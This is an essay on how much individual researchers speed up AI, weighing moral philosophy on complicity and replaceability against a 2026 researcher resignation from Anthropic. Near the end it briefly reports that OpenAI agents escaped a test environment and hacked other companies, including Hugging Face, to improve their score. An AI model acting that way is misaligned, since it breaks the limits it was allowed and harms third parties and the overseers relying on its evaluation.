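Companies still pay enormous sums for people who might have the next such idea. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight authors, left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Google got him back in 2024 through a deal worth about $2.7 billion, which also covered a technology licence and some of his colleagues. Less than two years later he left again, to lead architecture research at OpenAI. The price is good evidence that Google thought he was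 hard to replace, but weaker evidence about his effect on the field. A company can earn billions from a three-month lead over its rivals, even if the world's most advanced AI arrives only slightly sooner as a result.

### ChatGPT and learning from human feedback

People who worked on OpenAI's early language models have estimated their own effect on when superhuman AI will arrive. Christiano's main project there, from 2017 to 2020, was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Christiano meant it as safety research, but it also helped make chatbots successful products.

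Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, concluded that the research had been good on balance, because safety researchers needed a basic method before they could study its failures and build something better. Christiano thought that RLHF's commercial effect was modest, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. By a self-described "wild" guess, Christiano was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the top 10, and had sped it up by a few days in total.

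The guess of a few days fits the illustrative formula fairly well. For an average researcher among 5,000, the formula gives an effect of about three hours over four years. With only 500 comparable researchers, which may be more accurate for that period, it gives 28 hours. A few days is a few times that second average, which is plausible for someone who helped invent a standard method.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought that RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had brought AI about $10 billion in extra investment. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused company that had built RLHF, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI, so Habryka saw little sign that others were about to do it. Christiano replied that the public had simply not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out by GPT-4's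 release at the latest.

Their estimates were closer than you might expect from their argument. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to 16. Both estimates are for the release of what was then the world's most successful AI product, which was the work of a whole company, so one person's share would usually be much smaller.

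Estimates of how much OpenAI's language model work as a whole sped up progress are far less certain. One critic guessed in 2023 that, without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have taken three to seven years longer. Seven years seems too long, because Google already had a chatbot called Meena before Shazeer left in 2021. But Google refused to release it, citing safety, so the public might have had to wait long after the technology was ready. The effect on when superhuman AI arrives depends on what limits progress. If the limit is the supply of chips, OpenAI mostly made the earlier models arrive sooner. If the limit is ideas and the willingness to test expensive ones, OpenAI may have brought superhuman AI forward by much of the same amount.

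A reader of Christiano's post objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its benefits to safety should disappear along with its harms. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". That is a good reply, but it applies to the harms too. Christiano also admitted that the head start had been less useful than expected. The more advanced safety methods meant to follow RLHF needed models about 100 times larger than planned, so researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF.

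*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, uses Christiano's post as an example of a dangerous argument. Conjecture thinks that advancing capabilities does more harm than it appears to, even when others would soon do the same work, and that a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify it. That is a sensible standard for people judging their own work, since most of them want to find that it was good.

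Losing a week also matters more now than it did in 2018. Christiano didn't consider a week's acceleration a major harm then, partly because so little work was under way to reduce AI's risks. Many more people now work on those risks, using models much closer to the dangerous ones, so each week is more useful. Christiano's recent call for a pause, which Mowshowitz reports, is therefore consistent with the 2023 post.

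### How soon do rivals catch up?

Suppose a new training method makes models 10% better, and a rival would have found it four months later. For four months the best model is 10% better than it would have been. After that the difference disappears, except for whatever people built with the better model. If the model made AI research 1% faster over those four months, the lasting gain is about 1.2 days of research progress.

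Catch-up times seem to have become shorter. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Meta released a similar model, OPT-175B, two years later, and *Drivers of large language model diffusion* treats that release as the point when replication and open publication became the main way for others to get such a model. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a roughly comparable model four months later. Amodei now describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

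These gaps can make researchers look more replaceable than they are. A rival that copies an advance already knows the idea works, which may be the hardest thing to find out. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, but every competitor could see from its results that reasoning training was worth a large investment. Without that example, DeepSeek might have taken much longer to build its own reasoning model. A four-month gap is good evidence of a four-month effect only if the rival was already pursuing the idea independently.

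Researchers who change employers also shorten the gap. When someone like Shazeer moves from Google to OpenAI, OpenAI gains his knowledge of how to build large models, and his former colleagues at Google still know how to build them. So an engineer who leaves a leading company for its closest competitor may speed up the field slightly, even while doing the same work as before.

### Safety work and choices of direction

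Safety research probably has far fewer people than capabilities research, so each person makes up a larger share of it. If it has 500 researchers and its progress responds to labour in the same way as capabilities progress, three years of one average researcher's work would bring it forward by 21 hours. In a capabilities field of 5,000, a researcher would have to be ten times as productive as average to speed up the field by as much.

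Under the same assumptions, if an average capabilities researcher brings superhuman AI forward by two hours, each of the 500 safety researchers loses two hours, or about six weeks of one person's time in total. If the capabilities researcher is ten times as productive, the total loss is about 14 months. If time were all that mattered, three years of safety work by one new recruit would make up for either loss.

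Some research can't be sped up by adding people. *A note about differential technological development* gives an example in which superhuman AI is 26 years away and one essential line of safety research takes 25 years from start to finish. Work that brings AI two years closer would make that research finish too late, and no amount of extra work on other problems could compensate. The note therefore rejects most claims that a project is good on balance because it helps safety more than capabilities. A single researcher who brings AI two hours closer will almost never determine whether the safety research finishes in time, but the combined work of a large company could.

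Even in a small field, people can be easy to replace. If 200 qualified people apply for five safety jobs and there is no money for more, hiring one of them instead of another changes little. By the supply-and-demand formula, an extra applicant adds almost nothing when employers can't expand. Someone who brings in new funding, or starts a project that creates jobs, adds more.

A researcher's influence on a company's decisions can be harder to replace than their technical work. If two companies compete to lower pretraining loss, each will probably find much of what the other finds. They have less reason to make the same decisions about what to publish, which dangers to test for or when to release a model, because those decisions depend on the values of the people who make them. A researcher with a say in them should therefore consider what a replacement would probably decide, as well as how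 skilled that person would be.

The effects of even these choices may not last in a competitive industry. Google kept a capable chatbot from the public for a time by refusing to release Meena, which another company might well have released. Its refusal stopped making a difference in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

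## Is "what would happen without me" the right question?

A chemist called George has just finished a doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that refusing won't close the laboratory. The post will go to another chemist, who has no scruples about the research and would pursue it more zealously.

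The philosopher Bernard Williams invented George for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which he argues against utilitarianism and J. J. C. Smart argues for it. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone's happiness. By that test George should obviously take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly, but Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

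An engineer who dislikes what an AI company is doing, but stays because a replacement would be less careful, faces much the same choice. Estimating how much the engineer changes the arrival date of superhuman AI, whether by two hours or two weeks, settles that choice only if nothing else matters.

### Williams on integrity

Williams objects that the calculation leaves out most people's sense that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. If only consequences count, George is as responsible for the research he fails to slow down as for the research he carries out. Williams calls this *negative responsibility*.

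His second example is harder. Jim walks into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives. Because Jim is a guest, the captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all 20. The deaths would follow from Jim's refusal, but he would not have made Pedro shoot. Pedro has his own aims, and Williams thinks it is a mistake to describe the killings as something Jim does through Pedro.

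Williams takes integrity to involve acting from one's convictions, as well as avoiding wrongdoing. People organise their lives around commitments, such as opposition to a kind of weapon. A consistent utilitarian has to set a commitment aside whenever other people's plans change which action has the best consequences. George would have to do so because a rival happens to be keen on weapons. Williams finds the demand that George set his commitment aside absurd, because it cuts his actions off from the convictions they come from.

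A utilitarian might try to reach Williams's answer by counting George's guilt, or the bad example he would set. Williams explains why neither works. George would feel guilty because he believed that taking the post was wrong, but by the utilitarian's own calculation it was right, so his guilt is mistaken and shouldn't count for much. And George is too obscure to set an example. A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* suggests that a consequentialist could instead call two acts equally wrong but blame one person less for having better motives. That would explain why we think better of George than of his rival, but on this view George should still take the job.

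Williams does not treat integrity as absolute. He thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, and objects mainly to calling the answer obvious. He gives no rule for distinguishing Jim's case from George's, though he asks how much it matters that the captives are actual people in front of Jim rather than hypothetical or future ones. If that matters a lot, the AI engineer is closer to George than to Jim, because nobody can identify the people a less careful replacement would harm.

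The argument also applies only to people who already think the work is wrong, as Coxon does. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to be good, so hastening it doesn't go against their convictions.

### The excuse that someone else will do it

The philosopher Jonathan Glover took the opposite view in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Glover judges acts by their consequences, and he saw that this makes the weapons scientist's excuse hard to answer. If "someone else will do it" excuses weapons research, it also seems to excuse hired killers and concentration camp guards, since somebody can always be found for those jobs.

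He answers that the excuse usually leaves out side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, while the other candidates probably aren't choosing their work for its social value. Accepting makes weapons research look more respectable to colleagues. Refusing on principle makes it look slightly less respectable, and lets the scientist campaign against the work without seeming a hypocrite.

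Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job intending to do it badly, working just hard enough to avoid being fired. The scientist would have to deceive their employer every day, and Glover doubts that anyone can confine so much deceit to one part of their life. The scientist may also feel a self-disgust that no amount of calculation removes. The same warning applies to anyone who plans to join an AI company and quietly slow it down.

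Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves *spirals*. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer of them buy it, which lowers confidence further. Resignations from an AI company could work this way if each one made the next easier to imagine. But Glover admits that we can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow, so a person who resigns in the hope of starting one is unlikely to succeed.

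None of this guarantees that refusing is better. Glover accepts that the side effects may favour taking the job for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. He contrasts most people with Bertrand Russell, whose refusals made the news. Coxon's resignation did too, but most engineers' resignations would not.

### Sums that come out wrong

Another problem with individual counterfactuals is that when several people produce a result together, their impacts may not add up to the value of the result. Suppose two founders start a safety organisation that achieves something worth 1, and it would have failed if either had been absent. Each founder's counterfactual impact is 1. Now suppose three researchers solve a problem that any two of them could have solved. Each researcher's counterfactual impact is 0, because the other two would still have succeeded.

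| | Each person's counterfactual impact | Sum | What the group achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two founders, neither of whom could succeed alone | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Three researchers, any two of whom would have been enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The researchers' result is *overdetermined*, meaning it had more causes than it needed, so it would still have happened if any one of them had been missing. It would be odd to conclude from this that nobody solved the problem.

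The illustration with 5,000 frontier AI researchers has the same defect. Each of them brings progress forward by about 2.1 hours over three years, which adds up to about 1.2 years for all 5,000. But if all 5,000 stopped, and AI did no research by itself, all three years of progress would be lost. The total is too small because each individual estimate assumes that the other 4,999 keep working.

Overdetermination can hide harm as well as credit. In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines two people shooting a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each shooter can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

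Parfit limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is the two killers. Without that limit, the dancer Fred Astaire would count as a murderer too, because the victim would also have lived if Astaire and the two killers had all acted differently.

### Dividing credit with Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, from the mathematics of cooperation, divides a joint result so that the shares always add up to the total. Imagine the members of a group joining one at a time, and credit each person with whatever their arrival adds. That depends on who came earlier, so take the average over every possible order:

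person's share = average over all orders of (value with the person − value just before the person joined)

With two founders, whoever joins second completes the pair and adds 1. Each founder is second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. Three researchers can join in six orders, and the problem is solved when the second joins. Each is second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommended the Shapley value to people who want to do as much good as possible. It is the only formula for dividing credit that satisfies four simple conditions: the shares add up to the total, people who contribute identically get equal shares, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and a person's shares in separate projects can be added together. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but the Shapley value gives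 each of them half the credit.

In another of Sempere's examples, ten people independently copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it. The first release does 10 million units of damage, and the rest add nothing. Each person can say that the other nine would have done it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million units of the damage, which fits the common feeling that ten people can't all be innocent of harm they collectively caused.

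The shares depend on who counts as a separate participant. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity whose reminders persuade another 500,000 to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them essential, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, even though everyone has done the same things. An engineer's share of what an AI company does would also depend on whether we count the company as one participant or several thousand.

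### Does a fair share tell anyone what to do?

Sempere went further and argued that people should choose whatever gives them the largest Shapley value for their money or time. The main example has two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each.

If both donors fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P would have failed if either had withheld funding. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has an impact of 10. Donors who maximize counterfactual impact will therefore fund P and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Choosing by Shapley value would lead them to the better option, Q and R, because it credits each donor with 7.5 for P and 10 for a separate project.

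Critics replied by changing the example so that Bob has already paid $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can now complete P, which produces 15 units, or fund Q, which produces 10 and leaves P a failure. If she compares her share of the output, 7.5 units for P and 10 for Q, she funds Q and the world ends up with 5 fewer units. The same happens if Bob hasn't paid yet but is certain to fund P for family reasons.

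Parfit described the same problem 35 years earlier. He was criticising the simpler idea that each member of a group should claim an equal share. But in his two examples everyone's contribution is the same, so the Shapley value also gives equal shares. In both, flood water has trapped 100 miners, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift.

| | My share if I join | Lives I could save alone elsewhere | Total saved if I join | Total saved if I go elsewhere |
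|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four other rescuers are available | 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Only three other rescuers are available | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Someone who maximises their own share of the lives saved joins the rescue that doesn't need them, and ten people die as a result. The same person turns down the rescue that can't succeed without them, and 50 more people die than if they had joined. Parfit's rule is to choose the act that would lead to the best outcome, however many other people help to cause it.

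Defenders of the Shapley value answered that Alice's case misapplies it. If Bob's payment is final, it is part of the situation and he is no longer a participant. That leaves only Alice, whose Shapley value is 15 for P and 10 for Q. This is correct, but with one participant the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value, so Alice would make the same choice using either.

There is a better reply about decisions that are still open. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends Shapley values for cases of cooperation, arguing that people who consider only what would happen without them can take too much credit for a joint result and then choose badly. Donors also watch one another over many years. If Alice always waits until Bob has paid and then claims the whole benefit, Bob will notice and change what he does.

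But a careful counterfactual can include Bob's reaction. Suppose neither donor has chosen yet, and let *q* be the chance that Bob funds P. If Alice funds P, the expected total is 15q + 10(1−q). If she funds Q, it is 10q + 20(1−q). P is better only if q is above two-thirds, so a donor who thinks about outcomes will choose the worse project only if she is fairly sure the other donor will choose it too. The donors could fix this by talking to each other, but not by dividing up the credit. Parfit similarly argues that doing the best thing given what everyone else does isn't always enough. A person should also ask whether the group could do something better and would listen to someone who proposed it.

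Shapley values help people divide a prize or agree in advance who will pay for what, but the critics are right that a person deciding how to act needs to know which outcome each act leads to.

### Three researchers who each expect the others to do it

A counterfactual impact of exactly zero is also rarer than the example of the three researchers suggests, because people usually choose before they know what others will do. If each of the other two has a 90% chance of taking part, the third is needed when exactly one of them does, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

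Suppose each researcher could do something else worth 0.2. An 18% chance of securing a result worth 1 is worth only 0.18, so all three do something else. Together they produce 0.6, and the problem stays unsolved. If all three had worked on it, they would have produced 1. The best plan, in which two solve the problem and one does something else, gives 1.2. Each reasoned correctly from what they believed the others would do, but the same reasoning led the others to act differently. In a field as small as AI safety, everyone can avoid a dull but necessary project this way, so researchers need to agree on who will do it.

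### Effects too small to notice

Harms too small to notice can add up, so an engineer who makes superhuman AI arrive two hours earlier may not be excused just because nobody would notice the difference. Glover illustrates this with 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people at lunchtime. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can tell 99 beans from 100, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers have again lost their lunch.

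Glover concludes that if 100 acts like mine cause a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility. By this principle, the engineer is like a bandit who takes one bean from each of 8 billion bowls. Spreading the effect across that many people doesn't make the total smaller.

In Parfit's *Harmless Torturers* case, 1,000 torturers each used to turn a switch 1,000 times on one victim, and each turn made an imperceptible difference to the victim's pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the 1,000 victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before. He believes pain can get worse without the person noticing, but he prefers to argue from what the torturers do together, because that argument also works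 for people who think an imperceptible harm is no harm.

A related objection is that progress comes in jumps, so small contributions may have no effect. Suppose a company can release a model only on Mondays, and an engineer's work gets it finished two hours earlier. Usually this changes nothing, but occasionally it moves the release to the previous Monday. A week has 168 hours, so the chance of this is about 1 in 84, and the release then comes 168 hours earlier. On average, the engineer still brings the release forward by two hours.

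Parfit treats small chances the same way. On the estimates he cites, a voter in a large marginal state has about a one-in-100-million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were about 200 million Americans when he wrote, so the expected benefit of one vote to the country was twice what the average American would gain if the better candidate won. He adds that a nuclear engineer could not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

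Averaging stops working when people know where the threshold is. Glover's voter has no such reason to vote if they know a candidate will win by thousands. Similarly, an engineer who knows the model has to wait six months for a data centre can't claim a 1 in 84 chance of speeding it up. Most people at AI companies don't know that much about the schedule, so the average is the better guide for them.

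### Taking part in a wrong that would happen anyway

Some people refuse to take part in a wrong even when they accept that refusing prevents nothing. Glover names this view after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may enter the world, and even rule it, but not through him.

Glover admires people who live by the Solzhenitsyn principle but thinks it gives bad advice. They avoid doing wrong themselves, but others may suffer as a result. If Jim refuses to shoot, 19 more people die. Glover suspects that we like the principle because we confuse judging people with judging acts. We can admire a man who can't bring himself to kill and still think that he chose wrongly. We would admire him much less if he explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and was protecting his integrity even though 19 more people would die.

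Parfit's way of identifying the guilty group does little to settle George's case, though it seems to offer a middle course. If the laboratory's director could have closed it, the smallest group that could have prevented the weapons is the director alone, which excludes George. By the same reasoning, engineers could always point to the executives who decide what their company builds. Parfit's rule explains why two simultaneous killers are both guilty, but not why it might be wrong to carry out another person's wrongful plan, which is what people usually mean by complicity.

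Fairness is another reason to act when acting makes no difference. Glover discusses a car that six people can push uphill when eight have offered to help. Someone who slips away makes the others push harder, which is unfair. Not voting doesn't make voting harder for anyone else, so Glover sees no unfairness there. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, points out that this assumes unfairness matters only when it puts a burden on others. Many people think it is unfair to leave work to others even if doing so has no noticeable effect on them. An engineer who hopes colleagues will force their company to be more careful, but leaves the risk of speaking up to them, could be accused of this kind of unfairness.

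### MacAskill's defence of replaceability

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gives the fullest defence of the counterfactual test in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He asks which careers do the most good, leaving aside what anyone is obliged to do. His example is Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity. Like the surgeon in the 80,000 Hours example, she would make little difference there if the next candidate were nearly as good. If she instead takes a highly paid job and gives most of the money away, the person she displaces would probably have given little, so nearly all the good her donations do would not have happened without her. Taking into account the higher pay and her freedom to choose the best charities as well, he guesses that donating could do 40 times as much good as working for the charity.

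MacAskill then argues that Sophie may often do better still in a morally controversial job, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. If she turned the job down, someone else would take it and would probably cause at least as much pollution. So nobody is worse off if she accepts, and the people she gives money to are better off. Even the people climate change harms most would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation.

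With other jobs, taking the position changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat may harm different people from the ones her replacement would have harmed. MacAskill compares a trader who does less total harm than her replacement would have to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does at least as much harm, he thinks the good she does with the money she earns has to be much greater than the harm.

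MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George's integrity, but thinks most graduates are not in George's position. Many have no deep commitment against the job, and others have one that rests on a mistake. For example, someone who opposes oil companies because they damage the climate, but who could reduce the damage by working for one, would do more for the climate by joining. MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research, and Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

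His argument is strongest when someone else would do all the same work if Sophie didn't. If an extra applicant adds about half a worker to an industry, as the supply-and-demand estimate for hiring suggests, then Sophie's joining increases what petrochemical companies produce, and some people are worse off. She would then need the harder defence that the benefits greatly outweigh the harm.

A post on the Uehiro Centre's blog objects that people can feel fully responsible for the good they do with their money but less responsible for the harm done through their job, because they share it with colleagues. The post quotes a Wall Street veteran called Allen, who says that everyone in the mortgage securitisation industry together would have to give away more than they ever earned to undo the harm they caused. MacAskill could reply that this is true of the whole industry, not of one extra trader.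 But if every trader says so, nobody is responsible for the industry's harm, which is the same problem as with the ten people who copied GPT-2.

MacAskill excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as contract killing or guarding a concentration camp, partly because the moral reasons against them are much stronger. Whether frontier AI work belongs in that category is hard to say. It is legal and respectable, like work in oil and finance, but someone who agrees with Coxon that the companies are gambling with everybody's lives might think the reasons against joining them are as strong as those against some of the jobs MacAskill excludes.

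### Many people making the same choice

Another question is what would happen if everyone did the same, which parents ask children who drop litter. Glover reports the philosopher David Lyons's objection that the answer depends on how we describe the act. It would be terrible if all scientists worked on chemical weapons. But George should ask what would happen if every scientist took such a job *when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it*, and then little would change. The fuller the description, the closer the question comes to asking what happens if George alone accepts. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description gives a different answer, but following it can sometimes be disastrous. A country that disarms because it would be good if all countries did may not survive if the others keep their weapons.

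A newer version of the idea comes from decision theory. Under *causal* decision theory, people count only what their act brings about. Under *evidential* decision theory, they also count what the act indicates about the world, including what similar people are likely to do. Suppose an engineer has 99 colleagues who think much as she does, and she expects each to resign with a probability of 30%. If she resigns, she might reasonably raise that figure to 40%, which means about ten more expected resignations. Together with hers, at 2.1 hours of delay each, they add up to about 23 hours. A causal theorist would count only the 2.1 hours from her own resignation, because it doesn't make the others resign.

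Some decision theorists say she should instead choose a policy, as if she were deciding for everyone who reasons as she does. This is persuasive for two copies of the same computer program facing the same problem, since they must give the same answer. But people are much less alike, and two engineers can read the same arguments and choose differently because one has a mortgage. There could easily be two extra resignations rather than ten.

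This kind of reasoning can't help George, because his rival is described as lacking his scruples. It is more relevant at a company where many employees say they stay because a less careful person would replace them. If most applicants for their jobs hold the same view, each employee who left would be replaced by someone about as careful, so their reason for staying is false. But if all the careful employees resigned and only careless applicants remained, their resignations together would make the company more dangerous.

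### Three questions about one job

Williams, Glover and Parfit disagree partly because they have different situations in mind. Suppose an engineer is on a team of ten training a new model, and the company plans to skip a month-long safety test. The company would ignore one person who refused to work until the test was done, but it would run the test if eight refused.

"What would happen without me" is the right question if the engineer has to choose alone and can't affect what the other nine do. The answer has to include side effects, small chances and small effects on many people, as well as the work the engineer could do elsewhere. Refusing alone won't get the test done, so it makes sense only if there is another reason for it, such as having time for better work.

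If the engineer can talk to the others, the useful question is what the team could achieve and how likely it is to agree. A 10% chance of recruiting seven colleagues is worth a tenth as much as the test itself, while refusing alone achieves nothing. On Parfit's advice, if eight people have certainly agreed, a ninth has no reason of this kind to join because they would add nothing to the pressure, though fairness might still be a reason.

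An engineer who believes that nobody should build the model is asking what it is permissible to take part in. They answer that question before estimating the consequences, and the estimates then help only to choose among the remaining options. Anyone who accepts such a limit has to say where it is and whether it would still hold if the stakes were as high as Jim's. They also have to accept that other people may be worse off because of it. George can admit that the weapons will be ready sooner without him and still refuse, as long as he doesn't also claim that refusing has made anyone safer.

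## Should a researcher stay at, join or leave a company building frontier AI?

People who think superhuman AI could kill everyone have a weak case for doing capabilities work at a frontier company. They have a better case for doing safety work there, if they can object openly and afford to leave. Jacob Coxon was doing capabilities work at Anthropic when he decided to stop.

### Coxon's resignation

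On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned that day. In seven posts, which Revkin reprinted, he predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and gain real power and resources. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admit more fear in private than to the press.

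Coxon then explained why they keep building it. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but trusted nobody else to build it responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and objected to a private company taking it on everyone's behalf. He argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better course.

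Coxon ended the thread by asking researchers at AI companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He also asked whether they would keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He did not tell them to resign, and they could call for different conditions while keeping their jobs.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had worked at Anthropic for four months after moving from OpenAI. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what would come next because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

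So Coxon was objecting to the race itself, not exposing a particular breach. His short stay at Anthropic makes him a weaker witness about the company than the phrase "three years at both companies" suggests. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right. According to Stanciuc, Coxon was leaving the industry altogether.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

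Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, agreed with Coxon and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said the most senior employees tend to be the most worried. Marks thinks companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

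Hubinger's figure is less unusual than the headlines implied, though like all such estimates it is an opinion about something that has never happened. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI.

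Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports openly released models, believed that Coxon was sincere but considered human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He was more concerned about disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He expected the human bottlenecks in building models to keep AI from improving itself as quickly as Coxon feared, and he worried that talk of extinction would push everyone towards extreme positions.

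In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport is angrier with the people who stayed than with Coxon. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safeguards and run for days without supervision. He wants companies to stop building these agents, and thinks they would lose almost no revenue by stopping.

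If Newport is right, an engineer could stay at an AI company and refuse to work on that kind of agent. But Newport probably underestimates how much companies would give up by not building such agents. Hacking tools are easy to leave out of an ordinary product, whereas the ability to work for a long time without supervision is much of what makes an agent useful, both to customers and to a company that wants to automate its research.

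Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon did not say what anyone should do. That is only partly fair, because Coxon suggested agreements between companies and a possible temporary ban, though he gave no details of how either would work.

### What the resignation changed

Coxon's thread drew far more views than earlier resignations had. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views within five days, against about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. paddo attributes the difference to current employees confirming what Coxon had written. If that is right, much of the attention to his resignation depended on people who had stayed in their jobs.

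The timing may have mattered as much. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that by September most Americans opposed new data centres near them, which had hardly been a public issue when Leike left. A post can also spread because it is already spreading. Leike was more senior than Coxon but had a much smaller audience, so another researcher may not repeat Coxon's success.

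Within days, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He told CBS News that the speed of AI's progress was a warning sign (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. He also wanted companies and then governments to agree on limits.

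It is hard to tell how much Coxon contributed to this. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The other is an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, to get a better score. He does not give Coxon's resignation as a reason, although it may have affected when he published.

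The basic strategy did not change. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but he had begun before the resignation. Anthropic went ahead with its sale of shares. By late November it was a public company worth about $1 trillion (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), and it was losing allies in the safety movement. The resignation did not cause the first pauses in training. Nolan reported on 9 September that both companies had already taken steps to pause while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions.

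### Better us than them

Anthropic was founded on the argument that if someone is going to build dangerous AI, it should be someone careful. Amodei says that refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He hopes rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices in what he calls a "race to the top".

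Whether a careful company reduces the risk of disaster by competing depends on how much safer it is than its rivals and how much its presence makes everyone hurry. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster if a careless company builds superhuman AI first, and a 10% chance if a careful one does. If the careful company enters the race and has a 30% chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17%. But the extra competition also leaves every company less time for safety. If that adds more than three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the careful company has increased the overall risk by competing.

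A smaller safety advantage leaves even less room for error. If the careful company's own risk is 18%, its entry reduces the overall risk by only 0.6 percentage points, before counting the effect of the extra competition.

Some evidence suggests that companies differ in the precautions they take. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Anthropic came first of the nine companies with a C+, and none got an A in any category. The grades are based on public data and what the companies told the institute. They are a reasonable guide to which companies take more precautions now, but they can't show whether a C+ company is much less likely than a failing one to lose control of a superintelligence.

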